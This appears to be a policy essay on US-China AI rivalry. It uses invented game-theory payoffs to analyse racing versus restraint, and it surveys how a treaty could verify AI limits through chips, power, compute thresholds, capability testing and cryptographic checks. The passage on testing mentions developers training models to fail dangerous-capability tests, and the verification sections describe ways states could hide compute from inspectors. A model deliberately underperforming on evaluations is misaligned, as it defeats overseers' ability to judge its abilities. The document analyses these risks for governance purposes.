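The second premise is literally true, since neither country can fully protect its infrastructure from the other's hackers or prevent accidents in the other's laboratories. But the Cold War comparison requires a threat closer to nuclear retaliation, and AI creates none today that comes close. Losing control of very capable AI might one day be as severe a hazard, but no government can threaten to unleash that and then agree to withhold it. Two governments that limited AI could not count on assured retaliation to make cheating pointless, as the superpowers could.

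Matching the United States in AI would not by itself give China the kind of deterrent that the Soviet Union gained from its missiles, though it might make China's nuclear forces less vulnerable. If American AI threatens Chinese launchers and submarines, the threat is greatest while the United States is ahead, because China has fewer means of hiding them or misleading American sensors. China therefore has a reason to talk before it reaches parity. The United States also has a reason to listen, because if China doubted its ability to retaliate, it might build more warheads and keep more of them ready to launch.

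## Whether parity gives both states a reason to bargain

The fourth premise of the parity argument is that China and the United States would each do better with an agreement on AI than with a race. Shared fear of AI would not guarantee this, since two governments can both fear a technology and still prefer racing to any deal on offer. Whether the premise holds depends on what each country expects to get out of a race, which depends partly on how close their AI capabilities are.

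### A game of racing and restraint

This illustrative game uses invented numbers. Each country either races to build the most powerful AI or holds back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone, it scores +10 and the other scores −10. If both race, the country that starts ahead (the leader) wins with probability q, and each country's expected score falls by C because of the risk of disasters such as a war or a loss of control over an AI system.

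If both states race, the leader scores +10 with probability q and −10 with probability 1 − q, before subtracting C. Its expected score is therefore 20q − 10 − C, and the other state's is 10 − 20q − C.

| Leader's chance of winning (q) | Leader's score if both race | Other side's score if both race | Leader prefers mutual restraint if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −C | −C | C is above 0 |
| 0.65 | 3 − C | −3 − C | C is above 3 |
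| 0.8 | 6 − C | −6 − C | C is above 6 |

At parity, the chance of winning and the chance of losing cancel out, leaving only the danger of disaster. Both countries then prefer mutual restraint even if that danger is small. A leading country with an 80 percent chance of winning would prefer restraint only if the danger were much larger. Nobody knows the United States' chance of winning today, because a gap of around six months doesn't translate into a probability.

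Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make the same case with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead may be right to run, but two runners who start level would do better to call off the race.

They add that a government may fear being dominated more than it wants to dominate. Suppose losing scores −30 instead of −10. A leading state with q at 0.8 then expects 8 − 6 − C, or 2 − C, from a mutual race, so it prefers restraint once C exceeds 2 rather than 6. A cautious leading state might therefore accept a deal well before its rival catches up.

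*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds a fuller model from similar factors: the gap between a frontrunner and a laggard, the size of the winner's advantage, and the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause. It also allows for uncertainty about the technology, and examines how great that harm must be before restraint serves a state's own interest.

But a country can prefer mutual restraint and still race. If China holds back, the United States scores 0 by doing the same and +10 by racing. Parity doesn't reduce this gain from racing, because q matters only when both race. If China races, the United States scores −10 by holding back and, at parity, −C by racing. So as long as C is below 10, the United States does better to race whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both race and score −C, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

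An article in China-US Focus describes AI governance between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, and criticises Washington for putting its own interests first by deregulating. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, argues that companies can't slow down because of rival companies, and that countries face the same problem with each other. A deal between governments would therefore also have to bind the companies.

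### Whether a shared danger makes restraint rational

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the game's assumption that a country that races alone wins without any risk to itself. They start from two beliefs that supporters of a race already hold, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect themselves. If both are true, they argue, building superintelligence is dangerous for the builder too. Rivals might attack the project before it succeeds. The builders might lose control of a system capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces. And the people who did control it could gain enough power at home to end democratic checks.

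We can add this to the game as a disaster loss D that falls on both countries even if only one races. If D is 12, racing alone scores 10 − 12 = −2, which is worse than mutual restraint, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will now hold back as well. But if it expects its rival to race, and a mutual race also carries a disaster loss of 12, then holding back scores −22 and racing scores −12, so it races.

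Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Other writers call it a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, and that part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding mistakes such as reckless use of AI in a conflict. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that a nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the AI race is one.

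Martin and Kelly's claim that restraint is rational for each state holds in a trust dilemma if each expects the other to hold back. It fails in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint is best for the two states together but not for either separately. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, try to give each state grounds to expect the other's restraint by arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She proposes a pact with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither side has to rely on trust.

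I would not take it as settled that the game is a trust dilemma, since it becomes one only if D is large.

 

D is the probability of disaster multiplied by the damage, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive and easy to control could accept all their assumptions and still race. The risk that a rival would attack the project also depends on threats of sabotage that may not be believable.

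The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) also assumes that winning the AI race would be decisive, but its conclusion is much bleaker. It argues that the first country with AGI, unlike either Cold War superpower, might permanently disable its rival's means of retaliation. The article calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing the race.

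*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a formal version, in which greater danger does not deter the race. The game shows roughly why. Suppose Washington is sure that Beijing will race, so disaster threatens the United States whether or not it joins in. If the disaster does 12 points of harm, joining scores −12 and staying out scores −22. If it does 100 points of harm, the scores are −100 and −110. Joining is better by 10 each time because the harm from disaster counts equally against both choices.

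So Tan and the Lowy article describe what happens when each government expects the other to race, while Katzke and Futerman hope to change that expectation. The danger does not determine which outcome occurs. The cancellation also depends on a second racer adding little danger. If two racers cut so many corners that the disaster cost rose from 12 to 25, joining would score −25 and staying out −22, so a country would do better to stay out even if its rival raced. Miles Brundage, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks competition already makes companies careless about safety, which would raise the disaster cost when both countries race.

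Accidents might change what governments expect of each other. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist that real momentum usually comes only after a tragedy, and pointed to the standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown (*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, 2026). Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything. Ding's examples don't refute this prediction, because no chemical company or power station stood to dominate the world by neglecting safety.

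A lot therefore depends on how much winning is worth. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume as Brundage, doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet is quite safe from invasion. Even a perfect missile defence might not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. If winning were worth 4 in the game instead of 10, a loss of 5 from a disaster would be enough to make racing alone unattractive.

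Leaders may not see parity as a reason to bargain. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in April 2026 that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks. Chinese experts tend to see AI more as a source of economic growth, The Economist reports. If Beijing sees it that way too, Washington may be racing against an opponent with a different goal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the usual case for an American race assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be. China's leaders do want to lead in AI, but that doesn't mean they are rushing to build superintelligence.

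### When the weaker side can pay

Parity isn't necessary for a deal if the weaker side can compensate the stronger one. In the original game, with q at 0.8 and C at 2, the leader expects 4 from a mutual race and the other side expects −8. The leader would give up the race only for a payment above 4, and the other side would rather pay anything below 8 than race, so any payment between 4 and 8 leaves both better off.

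A similar range exists for every value of q. Because one country's win is the other's loss, a mutual race reduces their combined payoff by exactly 2C. An agreement saves that amount, which they can divide. With C at 2, the acceptable payments run from 4 to 8 when q is 0.8. At parity they run from −2 to 2, which includes zero, so neither side has to pay. In this game, the gains from a deal come from avoiding the danger of a race, and the balance of power affects only how the countries divide those gains.

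A bargain on equal terms would have practical advantages. The two governments wouldn't have to agree on how much one should compensate the other, which would be difficult because the compensation could take forms that are hard to value, such as chips or trade concessions. Neither leader would have to explain at home why the country was compensating its main rival.

If the United States is ahead when a freeze on frontier development begins, the freeze could itself be a concession to Washington, because the United States would keep its lead and China would give up the chance to overtake it. That may be enough to make the freeze attractive to Washington, but Salib expects China to reject this kind of deal.

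Some people want Washington to negotiate from a larger lead. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger export controls would improve the American position in any AI treaty talks with China. In the game, controls that raised q would let the United States demand more, but they would not increase the total gain from a deal. They might also convince Beijing that a treaty was another way to hold China back.

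A payment also does not remove the temptation to cheat. A leader paid 6 for holding back could keep the money and race alone for another 10. The weaker side would therefore want to pay in instalments and stop if it caught the leader cheating.

### Whether serious talks must wait for China to catch up

*Before parity*, the China Books Review essay, argues from the Soviet precedent that credible talks on controlling AI must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Until then, it recommends that Washington use its temporary lead to establish rules it would also like China to follow later. For example, a country whose new model crossed an agreed capability threshold would give others time to repair their defences, and Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model moved ahead. A country that leads but expects to be overtaken has good reason to want such a rule.

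Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives some support to the view that China will hold out. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and worry that a deal on AI would slow China down or lock it into second-tier status.

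The Economist, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese officials at talks in Geneva in 2024 refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips. In the game, the weaker side compensates the stronger one for stopping, but in Geneva China, the weaker side, demanded a concession before it would even talk. Beijing may have thought that Washington was more worried about AI, or it may have cared more about chips than about an agreement.

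China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons. It declines to join talks on limiting them because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller, with roughly 600 warheads against about 3,700 in the American stockpile. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would happily join the next day if the United States came down to its level, which nobody expected Washington to do. China is meanwhile expanding its arsenal, and the Arms Control Association says all three of the largest nuclear powers are modernising their forces.

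This fits the Soviet pattern, but China has not refused every nuclear agreement. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, though it has not ratified the latter. China's arsenal was far smaller than the American one both times, but neither treaty set a lower ceiling for China than for the United States. *Before parity* may therefore be right about caps on training compute, which could lock in China's inferiority, but too pessimistic about bans on particular uses that would apply equally to both countries.

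China might also wait because it expects better terms later. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over two years, the least the United States would accept for holding back falls from 4 to below zero. The United States would then have reason to hurry, while China would have reason to delay. But the longer they delay, the longer both countries race and risk disaster.

Parity would help the two governments bargain only if both recognized it, and they may disagree about who is ahead or by how much. Suppose Washington puts q at 0.8 and wants at least 4, while Beijing thinks the two countries are level and won't concede more than 2. They can't reach a deal, even though racing would leave them worse off in total. Estimates of China's lag vary enough for each government to find figures that support its view.

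### Why a close race can be harder to stop

Goldstein and Salib concede that two runners who start level should "run like mad" if they can't cancel the race. A runner with a 9.5-mile lead could jog and probably still win. Parity thus makes a truce more valuable, but it also makes each country compete harder without one.

Goldstein and Salib answer this for races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, a country whose AI is 5 percent better might gain about 5 percent more of the world economy, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. When two countries are nearly level, an extra investment gains little, and the rival can easily match it. They conclude that close competitors should race less.

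The view that parity gives both states a reason to bargain seems too optimistic if AI begins to speed up its own development. The first small lead may be worth little on its own but make every later lead easier to obtain, so a government that looks several steps ahead would compete hard for it. That would fit Stafford and colleagues' finding that close races are particularly dangerous.

A narrow gap also makes it easier for both governments to believe they will win. American officials might point to their computing power, and Chinese officials to how much their companies do with less of it. Suppose each government thinks its own chance is 70 percent. Each then expects 4 − C from a mutual race, so with C at 2, each expects to gain 2 and would want something from the other in return for stopping. Both estimates can't be right, but the governments may not find that out until they have raced.

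Still, Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that expects to lose the race may attack the leader's project, and that one of the few things that could prevent this is a race close enough for the follower to think it can win. *Before parity* likewise expects China to have more incentive for sabotage the further behind it believes it is. Parity may therefore make an attack less likely but intensify the race.

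### Promises and shifts in power

Even if the two countries reached parity and agreed to hold back, one might soon become stronger. For instance, a pause in training wouldn't necessarily stop either from building data centres, and the country that built them faster would have an advantage if the pause ended.

Suppose the countries are level today, with C at 2, but both know that q will be 0.8 in one country's favour next year. The rising country will then demand at least 4 to keep holding back, because it could expect 4 from racing. The other country expects −4 or worse if it waits and −2 if it races now, so it races now. Both end up with −2, though both would prefer permanent restraint at 0. The rising country might sincerely promise not to raise its demands, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise once it was strong enough.

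Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon described it in 1995 as one reason rational states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. Robert Powell developed the point in 2006, showing how a large, rapid shift in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides fully know each other's strength and aims. A hotline or an exchange of information doesn't solve a commitment problem, because the problem doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

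In the game, the outcome depends on the size of the shift. If q rose only to 0.6, the rising country could not expect to gain from a mutual race, and the declining country would have no reason to race first. Above 0.7, the demand would exceed 2 and the declining country would do better to race at once. The rising country could prevent this by making concessions in advance. If it handed over 3 today and took back 4 next year, both countries would do better than by racing now. But a country may not be able to hand over enough before it becomes strong, especially if its rival fears permanent domination.

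AI could shift the balance between the two states unusually fast. US and Soviet missile forces changed over years, but a country whose AI had taken over AI research might pull ahead within months.

A shorter time before AGI also weakens the threat of punishment. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states that choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A simpler version would have two equal countries play the original game every year, with C at 2. A country that cheats gains 10 once, but its rival then races every year afterward, and the cheater loses 2 a year. With ten years left, the cheater would lose 20 in total, more than it gained, but with three years left it would lose only 6, so cheating would leave it better off.

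RAND finds that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not secret attempts to reach AGI first, which the other side has to be able to detect. When AGI seems close, the only penalties that may work are those that would still apply after a country reaches it. Sytsma and Moon recommend designing these early, while ordinary penalties still have some effect. It is hard to see how anyone could penalise a country with a decisive strategic advantage, so these penalties could work only if AGI gave its owner a smaller advantage.

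In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the problem from the leading country's perspective. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would keep developing AI rather than pause, but would convince its adversaries that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. This is meant to stop a frightened adversary from starting a war to prevent American dominance.

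They identify two difficulties. The first is that a penalty that seems heavy today may look trivial to a country that has since become dominant. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, and a dominant United States might not need much of a reputation abroad. The second is that an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

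The other difficulty is that intentions change. Beijing might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change anyone who held it. Displays of goodwill today can't settle those worries, so Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible, though the most effective ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Nearer-term ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave.

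Patell and Guest are more hopeful if adversaries are uncertain. Beijing may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. Suppose Beijing puts the chances of these three things at 50, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the one before. The overall risk is then 10 percent. If American reassurances cut the last figure to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 5 percent, which might be low enough that war no longer seems worthwhile. They add that if Beijing expects to catch up within a few years, it has to trust American promises only until then.

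## What an AI agreement could count and inspect

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some cases required a visit, and a visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and underground tests stayed legal.

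No expert had calculated that either three or seven visits a year would be enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. He draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control. Access that lets inspectors confirm compliance also exposes secrets. Better monitoring technology also improves spying. Politicians, not engineers, decide how much verification is adequate, so opponents of an agreement can keep asking for more.

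These problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government fear spying more. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely.

He borrows the Cold War's verification methods but not its strategy. Verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, and he thinks a country that expected its lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to accept monitoring. This view is close to that of the parity argument's supporters, because two countries that both doubt they can stay ahead have more reason to accept monitoring.

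### Whether inspectors can count AI at all

Dodge and Hochberg's NIPP paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), rejects inspection as well as the nuclear comparison. In its example, a single model helps with legal work, a scam and protein research on the same day, and an inspector checking the inventory would see no change. They argue that countries compete over chip time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, none of which a treaty can inspect or cap.

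The example shows that an inspector can't tell what a model is for by looking at the machine it runs on, but inspectors might still be able to count the machines. SALT I capped launchers because satellites could see them, although the warheads inside mattered more. An AI agreement could likewise limit something countable as a proxy for the danger itself.

Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States to deny China cloud access and advanced hardware, including chips already in circulation, which requires knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They concede that enforcement has gaps. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

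They could answer that export controls are useful even if they leak, because every chip kept out of China helps, whereas a country that honoured a treaty might end up worse off if its rival hid a large cluster. That distinction is fair, and the case for inspection then depends on how large a cluster a country could hide and what it could do with one.

### Chips as a counterpart to fissile material

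A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), and the IAEA tries to detect anyone diverting it from civilian use. Hatz describes several proposals that treat advanced chips like fissile material. One is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the agency's methods to see which would apply to AI.

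The comparison with nuclear weapons works well on the supply side. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Inspectors could record serial numbers as chips left the factory and check them against what they found in data centres. In one respect chips are easier to control than plutonium, because a hidden stock of chips falls further behind with every new generation, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

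Inspectors can never account exactly for chips or nuclear material. Suppose a country has five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plants. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore uses cameras and seals as well as accounts, and chip inspectors would need similar measures.

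The comparison is weaker once the chips are running, because a chip that has spent a month training a prohibited model looks exactly like one that has spent it recommending films. Plutonium, by contrast, gives off radiation that instruments can identify. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this case to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat.

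After one training run, a model's owner can also copy it indefinitely, whereas each bomb needs its own fissile material. And the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which changes little from decade to decade.

A government could hide chips by buying them through front companies, reporting working ones as scrapped, or understating what its own factories produce. China makes AI chips, so export records would cover only part of its supply, and American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants. Washington would then learn which parts of the Chinese chip industry its export controls were hurting most.

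Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often confuse the IAEA's work with arms control verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verification lets rivals check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, and it can be very intrusive or entirely remote. Washington and Beijing would not be renouncing AI or its military uses, so an agreement between them would be more like the missile treaties, even if its inspectors used the IAEA's accounting methods.

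### Data-centre power

Electricity use is the easiest thing to observe from a distance. If each advanced chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can photograph the substation, power lines and cooling equipment without permission, and grid records could confirm the load if the host government shared them.

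Power consumption shows how much computing a site could be doing, but not what kind. The same building could train a model for three months and answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. Training usually keeps thousands of chips working in step, which leaves a pattern in the power draw and network traffic, but an operator could disguise the pattern by running other work alongside. A state could also hide a cluster's power use by dividing the cluster among several ordinary-looking sites, building it next to a power-hungry smelter, or generating the electricity on site.

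A cap in megawatts would become looser over time as well, because newer chips do more calculations with the same amount of electricity.

### Training runs above a threshold

Daley's test case for verification is a US-China agreement under which a training run above a set number of calculations would be legal only if its developer declared it and allowed monitoring. Each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if the figures didn't match.

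An inspector would see logs of which chips ran, for how long and how hard, but wouldn't need to see the model. The logs would let the inspector estimate the total calculations. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The table shows what it would take to train a model of the same capability if training became three times as efficient every year, again assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The tripling is only illustrative, but some improvement of this kind is very likely.

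| Years later | FLOP needed | Days on 100,000 chips | Chips needed for a 145-day run | Power for that many chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48 | 33,000 | 47 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16 | 11,000 | 16 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

If the two governments had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, it would cover this capability for the first year but no longer cover it after two. By then a country could train the model on 11,000 chips drawing 16 megawatts, a load that would not attract much attention. After four years, a Chinese company could train it in about eight months on the roughly 750 chips that the November 2026 export rule lets it rent without a licence.

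If Epoch's estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which performed about as well. A cap at that level would also have restricted American companies more than Chinese ones, because Chinese companies have learned to manage with less compute. Washington would therefore be unlikely to see an equal cap as fair.

The governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But each reduction would bring in more sites, until inspectors were monitoring universities and ordinary companies. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a very large run takes a lot of chips and power and leaves evidence before the model is finished. A fixed threshold can therefore help a government detect that its rival is attempting something new and very large, but it can't keep a known capability out of the rival's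 hands for long.

Shorter runs are also harder to catch in time. Suppose inspectors visit the right data centre at evenly spaced intervals, and a cheating developer doesn't know the dates. With Khrushchev's three visits a year, they would arrive every 122 days and always find a 145-day run in progress. They would find a 16-day run only about 13 percent of the time, and Washington's seven visits would raise that to only 31 percent. Inspectors who arrive after the developer has trained and copied the model are too late to prevent the violation. Daley therefore wants continuous monitoring during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

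A state could also evade the threshold without hiding any chips. It could split a training run among several companies or countries so that each part stayed below the limit, or train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by running it longer on each question, which takes computing power but no new training run.

### Testing what a model can do

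Governments worry about what models can do, such as break into a power company's network, and compute is only a rough proxy for that. They could instead agree on rules for any model that showed such abilities in tests. For example, the developer might have to secure the model's parameters or delay its release.

An inspector would see the model's answers and its success rate on set tasks. A rule based on these results wouldn't go out of date when training became cheaper. CAISI and UK AISI already test Chinese models, and they don't need Beijing's cooperation because the models are open-weight. China doesn't have the weights of America's closed models, so a testing agreement would require American companies to provide more new access than Chinese ones, at least while the best Chinese models remain open.

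Cheating would be fairly easy. A developer could submit a weaker version of its model, train the model to fail the tests that matter, or never disclose its best model. Testers would also want to keep their questions secret, so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Ben Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that some tests are dangerous in themselves, because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain knowledge of how to make them.

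IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German-language article from April 2026, argues that inspection is manageable because countries would need to submit only the models most likely to pose security risks. It compares this to New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected only selected parts of their arsenals. The comparison doesn't address how inspectors would identify those models. Russia could not easily hide a missile field, but a company can keep a dangerous model on a few servers, and a government that meant to cheat would not submit it.

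Researchers might one day settle the matter by examining a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusions that experts everywhere would accept.

### Bans on particular uses

The two governments could also restrict how AI is used rather than the models themselves, for example by prohibiting AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon or selecting human targets without approval. China may find these bans easier to accept than a cap on compute, but they are the hardest limits to verify.

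An inspector who examined a drone would see the airframe, the sensors and perhaps the software installed that day, though no army wants its rival to read the code in its weapons. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, which its operators could change after the inspector left. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties of verification and still found workable approaches for some agreements. But they concluded that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

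Inspectors could also track the computing that armed forces use for AI, much as they track nuclear material, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a report on Fujimoto and Benz's paper. They would then not need to inspect every weapon. But armed forces also use commercial models and data centres, so a government could have a civilian company train a model and then transfer it to the military.

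Bans on use may still be worth having. A government might learn of a violation from its effects or from intelligence, and some bans need little policing because neither side wants to break them. For example, a US president has good reasons to keep nuclear weapons under human control even if Beijing can't verify that. The US-China incident channel needs no inspectors because it doesn't limit anything.

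### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. As Daley summarises it, a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access may show it weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal even when both want the limits.

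An invented example shows how narrow the space can be. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 20 if it is caught. On average, it then loses by cheating once the chance of detection rises above one in three. Suppose also that each state gains 5 from the agreement, before counting the harm from the secrets it reveals to inspectors.

- Satellites and power records catch 20 percent of cheating and give away secrets worth 1. Both states can afford this, but it doesn't deter cheating.
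- Full access to data centres catches 60 percent and gives away secrets worth 8. This deters cheating but costs more than the agreement is worth.
- A new technique catches 40 percent and gives away secrets worth 3. This deters cheating and leaves each state better off by 2.

The third option could disappear in the ways Daley warned about. If the rival's AI could extract more from the same data, raising the value of the lost secrets to 6, the agreement would no longer be worth signing. And if opponents in Congress insisted on catching 90 percent of cheating, no available method would satisfy them. In the test-ban debates, opponents argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited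 it.

The trade-off is mildest for weapons that are easy to distinguish from civilian technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because of this overlap.

Frontier AI falls between these two. A big cluster is as easy to spot as a missile field, but the work inside may include commercial products, intelligence analysis and military projects. Someone monitoring a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces. An inspector's list of data centres could also be used to choose targets, which matters if either government is considering the kind of sabotage MAIM describes.

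### Checking the work without seeing it

Recent technical proposals aim to avoid the trade-off by replacing human inspectors with software. Unlike a person, who remembers what they saw in a laboratory, a program can report a single answer and delete the rest of the data, and both sides can read its code beforehand.

The best-developed method is confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The industry designed it for commercial customers, and Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing any organisation's data to the others. He thinks regulators and companies could use this approach at scale today.

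He doesn't think it would protect state secrets. Its designers were not trying to keep out the intelligence services of a great power, and Harack says it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. For that he suggests a stronger system, which would work in three steps:

1. While a model trains, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short codes calculated from the data, which reveal nothing about it but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
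2. The developer later takes the original records to a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. Computers there recalculate the codes to confirm that the records are genuine.
3. The computers run the agreed checks on the records and release only the result, for example that the run stayed below the threshold.

Nobody has built such a system, and Harack expects a complete one to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The two governments would also have to trust the hardware that produced the commitments, but Beijing might well distrust chips designed in California, and Washington would distrust Huawei's. The commitments would cover only declared chips, so inspectors would still have to use older methods to look for hidden clusters.

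Other work is at a similar stage. *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a scheme for checking which tasks a rack of computers performs. The scheme is modeled on inspections in which Americans spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. According to the post, many parts of the scheme still need extensive work. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up this research so that the tools exist if it ever needs them.

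### What inspectors could check today

Washington and Beijing could already verify some modest agreements. Each can find the other's largest data centres from space. If both cooperated and accepted some risk of leaks, each could confirm that a declared site was running its declared job, provided the work was commercial. Either could test an open-weight model as soon as its developer published it.

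Neither country could show that its rival had no hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, or that a weapon's software would not change within a week. An agreement to give notice of very large training runs is therefore technically feasible, but a permanent cap on what AI can do is not. David Sacks objects that the United States has no way to check Chinese promises, which is right about a cap but too sweeping about notification.

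Political obstacles may be harder to remove than technical ones. Panda and McKeon say politics, at home and abroad, was the main obstacle to strong verification even for nuclear weapons. IPG-Journal makes the same argument about AI. It says that countries could in theory have set up independent laboratories to assess weaknesses in critical software, but that distrust between the great powers prevented it.

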